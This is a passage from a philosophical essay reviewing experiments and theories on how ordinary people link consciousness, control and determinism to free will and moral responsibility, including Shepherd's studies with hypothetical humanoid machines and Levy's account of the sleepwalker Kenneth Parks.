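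Lam and Yeung think the evidence about consciousness is inconclusive. Stillman and colleagues found more conscious deliberation in free acts, and some of the people Monroe and Malle interviewed listed consciousness as a requirement. But in experiments that Nahmias and colleagues published in 2020, a link between consciousness and free will was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for whether readers thought the agent could feel emotions. Experience could still matter to people, since most of us think of emotions as things we feel, but some experiences may matter to them more than others.

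The review also gives weight to a finding by Forstmann and Burgmer that people who trust their intuitions believe in free will more strongly, while people who enjoy thinking do not. Lam and Yeung say this would be surprising if free will required conscious thought. It would not be very surprising even then, because how a person likes to think tells us little about what she thinks free will requires. Someone who hates running can still believe that a marathon takes a lot of it.

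Another reason for the verdict is that the review left out much relevant research. Lam, then a psychology student, excluded experimental philosophy, which uses surveys to study philosophical questions, because she considered it beyond her expertise. Shepherd's experiments, which vary consciousness directly, belong to that field. "Inconclusive" therefore fairly describes the psychological studies she reviewed, but not necessarily all the evidence.

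The samples limit even the firmer conclusion about choice. Of the 33 studies that can be matched to a country, 29 included participants from the United States. About a third of all 36 studies used only undergraduates, and half recruited through online platforms. In most of the samples for which Lam and Yeung could find education data, 59% to 90% of people had a degree. They also cite Berniūnas and colleagues, who argue that the phrase "free will" has no content shared across cultures. If that is right, asking for definitions in English may tell us what educated Americans mean by the phrase but little about how people elsewhere judge actions.

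Only seven of the 36 studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly recorded their plans before collecting data. Three of those seven had mostly significant results, compared with 15 of the 24 other studies that reported significance tests. These numbers are too small to prove that anyone left out disappointing results, but they are a reason to run replications.

### Blame without free will

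Most philosophers think that nobody can be morally responsible without free will. If ordinary people agreed, researchers could use blame as a substitute measure of free will. *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?* (Figdor and Phelan, 2015) tested whether ordinary people agree.

Their participants read that neuroscientists would soon be able to explain every human decision by chemical reactions in the brain, but would never be able to predict decisions such as whether someone will eat a banana today. Participants then said whether, if the neuroscientists are right, we can make decisions of our own free will and whether we are responsible for our actions. The researchers varied the wording across four studies. Each participant answered only one of the two questions in the first study and both in the other three.

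| Example of a decision | Question about responsibility | Yes to free will | Yes to responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a banana (different people) | Should we be held responsible? | 60% | 84% |
| Eating a banana | Should we be held responsible? | 65% | 76% |
| Eating a banana | Are we responsible? | 61% | 65% |
| Cheating at poker | Are we responsible? | 63% | 73% |

The gap in the first row is large, but the wording helps to explain it. Someone might think, as Schlick did, that we should hold people responsible because it improves their behaviour. When Figdor and Phelan asked whether we *are* responsible, the difference was no longer significant. A significant difference returned when the example was cheating, but the gap was ten percentage points among 101 people, or only about ten people.

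The order of the questions also affected the answers. In the second study in the table, of the 52 people who answered the free will question first, 29 said yes to free will and 40 said yes to responsibility. Of the 56 who answered the responsibility question first, 42 said yes to responsibility and 41 said yes to free will. Participants who had already said that people are responsible may have felt that they should also call them free.

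So the results show that some ordinary people think responsibility is possible without free will, at least when a question brings wrongdoing to mind, but not that people generally think so. Figdor and Phelan suggest that judgements of responsibility identify who or what caused something, while judgements of free will help to explain why it happened. In this causal sense, a falling tree can be responsible for a death. But nobody thinks the tree deserves to suffer for it, so people must mean more than causation when they hold a thief responsible.

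Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019), in *Responsibility without freedom?*, found that people considered someone more responsible when he had deliberated about his action, but more free when he had acted spontaneously. This is hard to reconcile with Stillman and colleagues' finding that remembered free acts involved more deliberation. Perhaps people judging a stranger take "free" to mean "uninhibited", while people recalling an act of their own free will think of a decision that mattered to them.

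The result also fits poorly with theories that define free will as responsiveness to reasons, because weighing reasons made people seem less free. It fits those theories better if they are read as accounts of responsibility. Vierkant and colleagues note that it matches positions like Fischer's, which separate the conditions for responsibility from the debate about free will.

Believing in free will in general is different from judging that a particular person could choose. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) argue that experiments which try to weaken people's general belief have little or no effect on their moral judgements because people judge a wrongdoer by his capacity to choose, without consulting that belief. However, *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* reports that people who believe more strongly in free will take a harsher view of everyday wrongs. Both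 findings can be true, since the 44-country study is correlational, and something else, such as a strict upbringing, might encourage both the belief and the harshness.

*Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (Noh, 2025) combined the results of psychological experiments and concluded that people also treat some existing AI systems as moral agents, even when they attribute neither consciousness nor free will to them. In an online survey, 975 people rated ChatGPT as no more able to feel pleasure and pain than a rock. But they judged a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, and gave it the highest responsibility rating of any AI system in the survey.

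People who blame the machine in the café may therefore still deny that it acted of its own free will. The comparison isn't exact, because a real AI system has makers and users who can share the blame. Noh found that people spread responsibility to users, programmers and manufacturers, even when they don't think those people did anything wrong. Someone who holds a self-driving car responsible for a crash may partly be complaining about the company that built it.

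## What people say when consciousness is removed and behaviour is not

Joshua Shepherd, whose experiments Lam and Yeung did not review, began with human characters who did something either consciously or not.

In *Free will and consciousness*, Shepherd (2012) reports that people tended to call an agent free when conscious states caused his behaviour, and not free when unconscious states did. The third experiment also varied whether determinism was true. Determinism lowered free will ratings too, but consciousness had the larger effect. This is striking because philosophers discussing free will have written far more about determinism than about consciousness.

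This doesn't explain why consciousness mattered, though. Someone who reads that an unconscious process moved a man to act may assume that he didn't really want to, or that he couldn't have stopped himself. Shepherd's next experiments addressed the first possibility by also varying whether the act suited the man's character.

### A punch on the blind side

In this experiment, Jim the darts player has a different condition, which leaves him with no conscious awareness of anything on his right. But if neurologists show him an X or a Y there and ask which it is, he always answers correctly, though he swears he is guessing. Jim has lost at darts again, and Larry, the winner, creeps up on one side of him, waves, and silently sneers. Jim punches him on the nose. In some versions Larry is on the left, where Jim is conscious of him, and in others he is on the right. Shepherd again made Jim either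 a brawler or a pacifist.

The 166 participants rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that Jim acted of his own free will. When Jim could see Larry, the averages were 5.64 for the brawler and 5.06 for the pacifist. When he couldn't, they were 4.17 and 4.21. Character made no significant difference, so people don't seem to care about consciousness here only as a sign that an act fits someone's values.

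But the average rating of 4.2 was above the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so people leaned towards saying that Jim freely punched a man he could not consciously see.

Shepherd suspected that some participants had not accepted that the punch was unconscious, and he had included a question to check. Of the 99 people who read that Larry was on Jim's blind side, 40 said Jim was aware that he was punching Larry. Their free will ratings averaged 4.68, compared with 3.85 among the 59 who said he was not aware.

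Shepherd says that the 40 did not read the story as he intended, but their answer is not unreasonable. A man who throws a punch in the dark knows he is throwing it, and nothing in the story says that Jim couldn't feel his own arm. Shepherd also didn't ask people who read that Jim could see Larry the same question, and he agrees that their answers would have been useful.

The other 59 are more interesting, because their 3.85 is also slightly above the midpoint. 21 of them agreed that Jim decided to punch Larry, although they had denied that he was aware of doing it. Shepherd thinks they found it hard to drop the idea that consciousness was somehow involved. A simpler explanation is that they believe people can decide things without being aware of it. If so, about a third of the people who understood the story as Shepherd meant it already accept what control theorists say about unconscious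 choice.

### Whose control the hand has

Shepherd designed the story about Jim's left hand to make the act more clearly unconscious, and the ratings fell much further. But the hand sometimes defies Jim, so the story seems to remove his control as well as his consciousness.

Shepherd replies that the punch suited the situation and took a fair amount of motor skill, so Jim may have had some control over the hand and lacked only conscious control. The punch does show that something controlled the hand, but it might not have been Jim. If Sally's driving instructor had turned the car with his own pedals and wheel, the turn would also have been skilful, but Sally would not have controlled it.

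Comparing the two experiments suggests that readers noticed the loss of control. Not seeing Larry lowered Jim's ratings by about 1.2 points on average, whereas using the wrong hand lowered them by about 3.1. Jim lacks conscious awareness of something important in both stories, but only in the story about the hand does part of his body often act against his intentions. The comparison is rough because the participants and the details differed. Shepherd says that we need more experiments to know what drove the judgements about the hand.

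Readers tended to agree that the brawler deserved blame for the left-handed punch (4.23) and was morally responsible for it (4.03). They did not tend to agree with either statement about the pacifist (3.20 and 3.37). They were also less sure in the brawler's case that he hadn't decided to throw the punch. Shepherd thinks that the description of a man with "KILL" tattooed on his fist made people want to blame him and distorted their answers. They may also have blamed him for being the sort of man who would have enjoyed the punch, whether or not he threw it.

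### Sal and the wallet

For his third experiment, Shepherd needed a character who would behave exactly the same with and without consciousness. He described a future in which people build humanoid machines, with computers instead of brains, that only an X-ray can distinguish from humans. Some participants read that the machines actually feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate about what to do. Others read that the machines do none of these things, even when they say "Ouch!"

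One of these machines, Sal, was the model for the machine in the café. When a man leaves without his wallet, Sal either steals it or returns it.

The 179 participants gave the conscious Sal an average free will rating of 4.98 and the non-conscious Sal 2.97 (partial eta squared = 0.34). It made no difference whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it, so people weren't denying him free will just to avoid blaming a machine.

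This is the strongest of Shepherd's tests because it is the hardest for a control theory to explain. If the machines behave just like human beings, they are presumably about as likely as we are to leave a wallet alone when a guard is watching, and to return it when they learn that the owner needs the money for medicine. So Sal should be equally responsive to incentives and reasons in both versions. Anyone who judged free will only by responsiveness would give both versions the same rating, but the ratings were two points apart on a scale from 1 to 6.

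Shepherd asked whether it makes sense to suppose that Sal is not conscious and still behaves just like a human being. Of 94 people, 68 agreed at least slightly that it does, compared with 76 of 83 for the conscious Sal. The other 26 rated the free will of a character whose description made no sense to them. We can't tell what they imagined instead, but it may have been an ordinary clumsy robot, which would be less responsive than a person.

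### Not consciously deliberating

A more serious problem affects everyone who read about the non-conscious Sal. They were told that the machines don't experience pain, emotions or colours, but also that they don't "*consciously* deliberate about what to do". Sal could still deliberate unconsciously. But if a friend tells you that she didn't consciously ignore you at a party, you will probably conclude that she didn't choose to ignore you, not that she chose to do it unconsciously. Readers may likewise have concluded that Sal didn't deliberate at all.

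The word "conscious" may suggest a loss of control even without that clause. Sytsma and Snater (2021) argue in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will* that in ordinary speech the word mostly concerns being awake, being aware and exercising control. Philosophers use it for experience, but the dictionary definitions quoted in their *Supplemental Materials* include "deliberate; intentional". A conscious effort to be polite, for example, is a deliberate one.

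They also asked 886 people from more than 100 countries to imagine that scientists had made a copy of them. Some imagined an android with a computer simulation of their brain, and others imagined an exact physical copy, molecule by molecule. People were less confident that the android would feel pain than that the physical copy would (4.25 against 4.88 on a seven-point scale). Their confidence that the copy would be conscious (4.70 for the android and 4.79 for the physical copy) or have free will (4.35 and 4.62) did not differ significantly. So people can doubt that something feels pain without being much less willing to call it conscious.

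Shepherd's own results also suggest that readers thought the non-conscious Sal had less control than the conscious one, although the two did exactly the same thing. Shepherd asked whether Sal was in control of his behaviour and whether he decided to take the wallet. Shepherd doesn't give the average ratings, but he reports that they closely followed the free will ratings.

There are two ways to explain this. Perhaps people denied that Sal was free because he felt nothing, and then rated his control low because they had already judged him unfree. Or perhaps they denied that he was free because they thought a machine without consciousness can't really choose or control what it does. In that case they would agree with the control theorists about what free will is and disagree only about whether Sal has it.

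Shepherd thinks the connection between consciousness and free will goes beyond the effects of consciousness on behaviour. But he also suggests that people may regard the experience of deliberating as part of deliberation itself, which would make unconscious deliberation impossible by definition. The philosopher Declan Smithies defends a similar view, that a state can play a role in reasoning only if it is conscious or its content is accessible to consciousness. If ordinary people agree with Smithies, mentioning deliberation was not a flaw in the experiment, because removing consciousness would have removed deliberation anyway. But people would then care about consciousness because they think choice requires it, not because they think a free agent needs it in addition to choice.

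When Nahmias and colleagues described robots as conscious or not without mentioning deliberation, consciousness had only a small effect on free will ratings and no significant effect on ratings of reasoning or responsibility. Their robots and questions differed from Shepherd's in other ways, so this does not directly test how much the clause mattered. A direct test would require telling readers that the non-conscious Sal compares his options, considers the owner and can stop himself, all without feeling anything, and then asking whether they believed it.

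### Mr. Q and his boss

In a later experiment, Shepherd did tell readers that a character without conscious control could still have enough control. He built on the work of Joshua May, who had proposed that two features make people more likely to call an act free:

- Liberty: the agent has at least two genuine options.
- Ensurance: the act depends in an appropriate way on the agent's mental states and surroundings.

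Liberty is close to what incompatibilists care about, and Ensurance is close to behavioural control. May thought that neither was necessary or sufficient for free will. He tested this with stories about a woman who stole a necklace, either after ordinary deliberation or because brainwashing had given her a powerful urge. Both features raised free will ratings. But brainwashing involves a manipulator, who might affect people's judgements separately, so *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will* (Shepherd, 2017) replaced brainwashing with a failure of self-control and added consciousness as a third feature.

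His character, Mr. Q, sometimes shouts obscenities when he is angry, and wishes he didn't. Psychologists tell him the problem lies in his brain's impulse-control mechanisms. These mechanisms are conscious in some versions and not in others, but in both he has enough control to keep quiet if they are focused in the right way. One morning his boss infuriates him, and he will lose his job if he swears. With Ensurance, the mechanisms are focused and he keeps quiet, but without it they aren't and he swears.

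Shepherd varied Liberty by asking readers to imagine that the universe begins again and again from the same starting point with the same laws. In the version with Liberty, some things may happen differently, while in the version without it everything happens in exactly the same way every time.

Each of the 456 participants read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Mr. Q acted of his own free will.

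| Universe and type of impulse control | Keeps quiet | Swears |
|---|---|---|
| Things may go differently, conscious | 5.51 | 4.76 |
| Things may go differently, not conscious | 4.63 | 4.45 |
| Everything repeats, conscious | 4.61 | 3.50 |
| Everything repeats, not conscious | 3.49 | 2.88 |

Averaged over the other features, Liberty raised the ratings by about 1.2 points (partial eta squared = 0.125), Ensurance by about 0.7 (0.041) and consciousness by about 0.7 (0.049). All three effects were significant.

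Determinism mattered more than consciousness this time, the reverse of what Shepherd found in 2012. Which feature matters more evidently depends on how a story presents them. Mr. Q is an ordinary conscious man in every version and is unaware only of something in his brain, whereas the repeating universe is hard to overlook.

Shepherd also asked whether consciousness matters in its own right or only because it gives people options or control. He reasoned that if consciousness worked through Ensurance, for example, its effect should depend on whether Ensurance was present. No feature's effect depended significantly on whether another was present, and he concluded that each is an independent part of the ordinary concept of free will.

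This reasoning has a gap, because readers might think a conscious Mr. Q has slightly more control over himself in every version and raise his rating by the same amount each time. Consciousness would then have the same effect throughout, even though readers cared about it only because of control. The effect may also have varied, since consciousness added about 1.0 to his rating when he kept quiet and about 0.5 when he swore, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

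The effect of Ensurance is hard to interpret for a different reason. People who read about successful self-control judged whether Mr. Q kept quiet freely, while the others judged whether he swore freely. People may be more willing to call someone free when he does what he wants and keeps his job.

When asked what had influenced them, between 65% and 84% of participants mentioned the kind of universe Mr. Q lives in, either alone or with his impulse control, in the cases where everything repeats, compared with between 38% and 48% in the cases where things may go differently. Shepherd thinks this and the effect of Liberty support incompatibilism as the ordinary view better than they support compatibilism. But even where everything repeats, the average rating was 4.61, above the midpoint of 4, if Mr. Q consciously controlled himself. Many people therefore seem to think that determinism reduces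 free will without removing it.

We can learn less about consciousness from the reasons people gave, because the only other fact on the list was whether Mr. Q's impulse control was consciously (or non-consciously) focused in the right way. People who chose that fact may have been thinking of the consciousness, the control or both.

It helps to put the four stories side by side.

| Story | What consciousness is missing | What happens to control | Average fall in free will rating |
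|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's left hand | Conscious control of one hand | The hand sometimes defies him | 3.1 on a six-point scale |
| Sal | All of it | He no longer consciously deliberates | 2.0 on a six-point scale |
| Jim's blind side | Sight of Larry | He hits a man he can't consciously see | 1.2 on a six-point scale |
| Mr. Q | Awareness of his impulse control | He still has enough if it is focused | 0.7 on a seven-point scale |

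Ratings fell further for Jim than for Sal, even though Jim is fully conscious and lacks only conscious control of his left hand, while the non-conscious Sal has no experiences of any kind. If people cared only about how much consciousness an agent has, ratings should have fallen further for Sal. One could reply that only consciousness of the particular act matters, but both Sal and Jim's hand lack that, so the falls would be equal. The difference is easier to explain if readers were also responding to the loss of control, which is most obvious with the hand.

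The stories differ in too many ways for this to prove anything about Sal in particular. Experience may still matter somewhat, since his rating fell by two points even though he behaved no differently.

### From determinism to consciousness

In all these experiments, researchers change an agent's consciousness and see whether judgements of free will change. They can also change how an agent acts and see whether people think it is less conscious. Some earlier evidence suggested that people would. Adam Arico and colleagues had asked people to decide as fast as they could whether various things have feelings such as pain and anger. People took longer to say no for insects than for vehicles, perhaps because we are inclined to think that anything resembling an agent is conscious.

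Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, described a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. Some participants read that it works deterministically, so it would behave the same way every time it received the same inputs. Others read that it could behave differently each time, even with the same inputs. All participants then rated how much they agreed that the humanoid probably has a conscious mental life, meaning that it consciously sees colours, experiences emotions and makes decisions.

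The average rating on a seven-point scale was 2.54 for the deterministic humanoid and 4.17 for the other. People had read nothing about whether either machine felt anything.

Participants may only have been denying that a deterministic machine makes decisions, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people and left decisions out of the statement. The averages were 2.71 and 3.98, so determinism also affected what people thought about colours and emotions. Sal's description needs the same kind of change to its wording.

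The description of determinism may also have misled readers. In a deterministic world, a person who hears the same joke twice may laugh only the first time, because she remembers it. But a machine that does the same thing every time it gets the same input sounds as if it never remembers or learns anything. Readers may have doubted the machine's consciousness because they pictured something much cruder than a human being, even though they were told it behaves almost exactly like one.

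Björnsson and Shepherd expected controllability to have a similar effect. Some participants read that scientists could predict what the humanoid would do and could often arrange situations to make it do what they wanted. Others read that scientists could not. The averages for consciousness, 3.22 and 3.72, did not differ significantly.

A third experiment, with 300 people, used similar descriptions and asked about more than consciousness. The table shows how strongly people agreed with five of the statements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

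| Statement | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is conscious | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.38 |
| It has free will | 1.96 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 3.90 |
| It deliberates and makes choices | 2.33 | 4.06 | 3.59 | 4.26 |
| It knows right from wrong | 2.64 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.62 |
| It is morally responsible | 2.23 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 3.51 |

Determinism significantly lowered all five ratings, though its effect on the consciousness rating was much smaller than before. Controllability significantly lowered the ratings for free will and deliberation but not for consciousness. So people can become less willing to say that a machine has free will without becoming less willing to say that it is conscious.

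This fits poorly with the simplest explanation of determinism's effect, which is that people deny that a deterministic machine has free will and then infer that it isn't conscious. Determinism lowered ratings of free will by 1.42 points and of consciousness by 0.63, or about 0.44 points of consciousness for each point of free will. Controllability lowered ratings of free will by 0.99. If people had made the same inference, consciousness ratings should have fallen by about 0.99 × 0.44 ≈ 0.44. Instead they were 0.18 higher for the controllable machine. A study of 148 people could miss a difference of 0.44 by chance, so we can't rule the explanation out, but the result doesn't support it.

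### Which judgement leads to which

Björnsson and Shepherd used the ratings for the deterministic and indeterministic machines to look for the route from determinism to consciousness. They compared many diagrams in which arrows run from the description of the machine to people's ratings, and from some ratings to others. The ratings included two that are not in the table above: whether the machine's wants and beliefs explain its behaviour, and whether factors outside its control do. They scored each diagram with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which can be written here as

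BIC = χ² − d × ln(n),

where χ² measures how badly the diagram fits the ratings, d is the number of possible links that it leaves out, and n is the number of people. Lower scores are better. The best diagram left out 15 of the 28 possible links and had a χ² of 17.22. With 152 people, its score was 17.22 − 15 × 5.02 ≈ −58.1. Adding a link costs about 5 points, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than that.

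The best diagram in which determinism affected consciousness only directly scored about 3.6 points worse than the best diagram overall. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, the odds are roughly 6 to 1 that at least one other rating plays a part. Including a direct arrow from determinism to consciousness also made the score worse, by about 2.5 points, so the effect probably runs entirely through other judgements.

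Free will, deliberation and moral knowledge are the most likely to have a direct arrow to consciousness. The scores don't show which of them does, because leaving out any one of these arrows barely changed the scores. There was some evidence against a direct arrow from moral responsibility, and strong evidence against one from wants and beliefs.

The results do show that some judgements are closely connected. Removing any link between consciousness and moral knowledge worsened the score by about 40 points, and removing any link between consciousness and free will worsened it by about 20. But the arrows could run either way. Someone might think that a machine can't know right from wrong because it isn't conscious, or doubt that it is conscious because it doesn't seem to know right from wrong. For wants and beliefs, the evidence favoured an arrow from consciousness, so people may be reluctant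 to say that a machine wants something unless they think it is conscious.

All this assumes that the diagrams include every important influence. Björnsson and Shepherd also acknowledge that people may not have distinguished carefully between such complicated statements, and may have answered most of the questions from a general impression of how much of an agent the machine was. We could then learn little from the analysis about how the separate judgements are related, though determinism would still have made people think the machine was less conscious.

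On either interpretation, ordinary people don't separate consciousness from agency the way the table of four thieves does. Readers who are told that a machine is not conscious also doubt that it chooses, and readers who are told that it is deterministic also doubt that it feels. The two judgements are distinct, since controllability affected only one of them. But they are linked closely enough that a survey about the machine in the café has to measure how much control people think it has, rather than assume that they accept the story's description.

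Björnsson and Shepherd speculate that the same connection may explain why philosophical zombies are so hard to imagine. When we picture an agent, we think of it as conscious by default, and we then have to override that thought although its behaviour has not changed. This explanation would leave open whether the default is just a habit of the human mind or a sign that agency requires consciousness.

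## Which part of consciousness people care about, and why it might matter

Sal loses his pain, his emotions, his sight of colours and his conscious deliberation all at once, so we can't tell which of these losses lowered readers' ratings of his free will. Philosophers who think free will requires consciousness also have to say which part of consciousness they mean. They might mean that free agents think about their own motives, know what they are doing, or have feelings about how things turn out. A creature might do one of these without the others.

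Nahmias and colleagues complain that most writers on free will take its connection to consciousness for granted. Some philosophers have argued that free agents must at least experience themselves as free. Nahmias and colleagues reply that if this experience causes nothing, it is a mystery how it could make anyone free. If it does cause something, its defenders have to explain what an agent would lack if they behaved the same way without it. The same dilemma applies to any other feature of consciousness that free will is said to require.

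### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One hates his craving and wishes he didn't act on it, while the other is glad of it and would try to restore it if it faded. Both have a first-order desire for the drug, but they differ in their second-order desires, which are desires about which desire to act on. Frankfurt thought the contented addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he could not have resisted, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Gary Watson later proposed a similar theory based on a person's values instead of second-order desires. Both theories are deep-self theories.

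Endorsing a motive may not require consciousness, though it sounds as if it does because we picture the addict lying awake and asking himself whether he wants to go on like this. Suppose the café machine has a routine that compares its goal of collecting wallets with its long-term plans and strengthens or weakens that goal accordingly. The machine would then have something that works like a second-order desire. Dennett's imagined non-conscious creatures could evaluate themselves in the same way. Anyone who denies that these creatures can endorse a motive has to explain what conscious experience would add.

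Watson also asked why second-order desires should count as what the person really wants. They are only more desires, and the addict may have acquired his wish to be rid of the craving as thoughtlessly as the craving itself. If he needs a third-order desire to endorse the wish, he will need a fourth to endorse the third. Frankfurt's later answers relied less on layers of desire and more on what a person cares about.

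Ordinary judgements give this proposal little support so far. Shepherd found that it mattered far more to people whether Jim threw a punch consciously than whether the punch fitted his values. But Shepherd varied Jim's lasting character, not whether Jim approved of the urge to punch, so Frankfurt's two addicts would make a better test.

### The sleepwalker

On 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, got up from the couch, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents. He choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Parks pleaded not guilty to murder, saying he had been sleepwalking. He and many of his relatives had a history of sleepwalking, he remembered the night only in fragments, and two overnight recordings showed abnormal sleep. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

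Parks had steered the car and found the right house, so he had a good deal of control over his movements, but Neil Levy argues that he was not responsible because he was not aware of what he was doing. As Caruso (2015) explains in *Précis of Neil Levy’s Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Levy holds that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. By "conscious" he means that the person could easily call the information to mind without a leading question, and that it is already affecting what she thinks or does. This is close to access consciousness. Her responsibility depends on the facts as she sees them, so she earns no praise for giving to a good cause if she believes the money will promote cannibalism.

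Levy relies on the global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems that otherwise work separately. Without this broadcast, a person can still follow what Levy calls an action script, a chain of practised movements in which each triggers the next, as drivers do when they change gear. One woman who had taken a sleeping pill got out of bed, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks. She remembered nothing about it afterwards.

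A script reacts only to the cues that practice has built into it. Parks could follow the road, but his mother-in-law's pleas could not reach his beliefs and values. Levy concludes that the attack did not express Parks's attitudes and that Parks lacked guidance control. Some reason might have stopped the script, so it was weakly responsive in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, but it could not recognise reasons in an understandable pattern.

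This gives consciousness a clear function that doesn't require feeling. Levy says that philosophical zombies lack nothing in the way of awareness, so the café machine would meet his condition if all its planning could draw on the fact that the wallet belonged to somebody who would miss it. His argument also depends on neuroscience, because he would lose his reason for requiring awareness if unconscious information turned out to guide behaviour just as flexibly as conscious information does. In 2025 a large collaboration tested the global workspace theory against a leading rival and found evidence against some predictions of both.

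Hidden prejudice is a harder case than sleepwalking. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and the researchers varied which was which. Participants preferred the man either way, and thought whichever quality he had was more important for the job. Levy holds that a participant who would have rejected the choice on realising it was sexist is not directly responsible for its sexism, though a woman who lost the job might find this too generous. The participant checked his decision against his values, but the reason he checked was one he had unwittingly made up.

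Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, accepts Levy's thesis but argues that it excuses many more people than Levy admits. In one experiment he cites, people unscrambled sentences and then went to find the experimenter, who was talking to someone. Of those who had read words such as "rude", 67% interrupted, compared with 16% of those who had read words such as "polite" and 38% of a control group. None suspected that the words had influenced them. In another study, Israeli judges granted parole in 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none by the end.

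Levy thinks people in such experiments are usually still responsible. He discusses one in which trainee ministers on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Only 10% of those in a hurry stopped to help, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. They may not have realised how much the hurry influenced them, but they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help.

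Levy seems right about the people who interrupted, since they presumably knew that they were interrupting. The judges are more difficult. A judge who refuses parole because he is tired knows that he is refusing it, but what makes the refusal unjust is the reason for it, which he doesn't know. That puts him in the same position as the participant who chose the male police chief. (It is less clear how often this happens. Researchers have often failed to reproduce effects like that of the rude words, and critics of the parole study point out that the cases did not come up in random order.)

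### Having something at stake

By 1999 Frankfurt was writing that free agents guide their conduct by what they really care about. David Shoemaker and Chandra Sripada connect caring closely to emotion. According to Sripada, caring about something gives a person a basic motive that many of her other desires serve. She wants to keep this motive and would feel its loss, and her emotions depend on how things go for whatever she cares about. If Paul cares about children in Sudan, for example, he is liable to feel sad when things go badly for them.

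Nahmias and colleagues turn this into an argument that free will requires experience:

1. An agent has free will only if things can matter to it.
2. Things can matter to an agent only if it can feel good or bad about them.
3. Feeling good or bad about something requires phenomenal consciousness.
4. So free will requires phenomenal consciousness.

They add that agents plausibly need to foresee how they would feel about each option, and that moral decisions require the capacity for guilt, gratitude and the other reactive attitudes. They accept that an unfeeling robot might reason and behave just as we do, but think it would still lack free will because it would not care what it decided. Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019) finds this a reasonable explanation of why people link freedom to feeling, since an entity without emotions may not have the right kind of stake in its decisions.

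Shepherd and Levy's *Consciousness and Morality* also connects consciousness to moral knowledge. On that view, feeling matters because it lets the agent understand the value of pleasure and pain, whereas Nahmias and colleagues think it matters because it gives the agent something to lose.

The first premise of Nahmias and colleagues is open to doubt. Suppose two people play the same hand of poker in the same way, one with her rent money and the other with plastic chips. Only the first has much at stake, but both choose their cards freely. So stakes seem to affect how important a choice is rather than whether it is free. Nahmias and colleagues could answer that even the second player cares a little about winning or having a pleasant evening. It is harder to say whether an agent that cared about nothing at all would be choosing or just producing moves.

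Someone who understands mental states mainly by what they do could reject the second premise. A machine that pursued one goal for years, arranged its other goals around it, and resisted attempts to remove that goal would do most of what Sripada's caring agents do, lacking only the feeling. Nahmias and colleagues say this isn't really caring, but List could call it caring in his thin sense and treat experience as a separate question.

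Requiring moral emotion also has awkward results. A con man who has never felt guilt still seems to cheat people freely, and most of us think worse of him for his lack of guilt. A defender could say that fear and pleasure are enough for free will and that guilt is needed only for responsibility. But then the con man would be free but not responsible, a conclusion his victims would be unlikely to accept.

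### Habits with a conscious history

In *Indirect Compatibilism*, Latham criticises theories on which an act is free only if conscious processes directly cause it. In Latham's example, Luca gets up, showers, dresses, locks the door and pats a cat, all with little thought. She first deliberates at the top of the road, when she has to decide where to buy coffee. These theories imply that she did nothing freely before then. Latham proposes that an act is also free if an unconscious process causes it and conscious processes have shaped that process in the right way.

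He uses "action procedure" to mean an unconscious process that reliably produces one kind of action. A pianist may practise a passage one finger at a time until she can play it without paying attention. A tennis player can't consciously control how he returns a 180-kilometre-an-hour serve, but he can choose beforehand what kind of return to make. People can consciously create a procedure, update it, turn it on or off, and perhaps destroy it. On this view, Libet's participants flexed their wrists freely even if no conscious decision came just before each movement, because they had set up a procedure for it by consciously agreeing to do the task.

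The difficult cases arise when someone has only some of these powers. A man may train himself to do something for a reward, then be unable to stop when it starts to bring punishment. Or a surgeon may secretly give a woman a habit overnight that she can turn off whenever she likes. Latham expects most people to doubt that the man or the woman acts freely, but he does not treat any one power as essential. He suggests that an act is free if the agent has enough influence over the procedure, and that we may demand more influence when the stakes are higher.

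Latham considers someone who gets off the train at his usual stop out of habit, which makes him late for his partner's work reception. By everyday standards he got off freely, but he is less to blame than someone who consciously chose that stop in order to be late. Letting the standard for acting freely rise with the stakes explains this well. It also means two people could agree on every fact about how someone came to act and still disagree about whether the act was free.

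Markus Schlosser's *Dual-System Theory and the Role of Consciousness* sets stricter conditions for a habitual act to be intentional. The agent must have formed the habit by acting with conscious intentions, or have consciously endorsed it later. The intention must also still be accessible to consciousness, and the agent must still be willing to endorse it. The installed habit does not meet these conditions unless the woman finds out about it and approves.

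Even when a trait began with a conscious choice, that may not be enough to blame someone for what they later do because of it. Manuel Vargas describes Jeff, who at fifteen sets out to become more of a jerk because jerks seem to do better with girls. He succeeds, and decades later, as a manager, he dismisses employees rudely without noticing that he is rude. He consciously chose to become this way, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen how he would one day treat the employees he dismissed.

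Latham deliberately leaves open which conscious processes confer freedom. They might be reasons, desires or deliberation, so his proposal can extend other theories to habits but cannot be used to choose between them. If a machine could set up and revise its own habits by deliberating without experience, we would still have to ask whether that was enough for freedom.

### Huckleberry Finn and the forgotten promise

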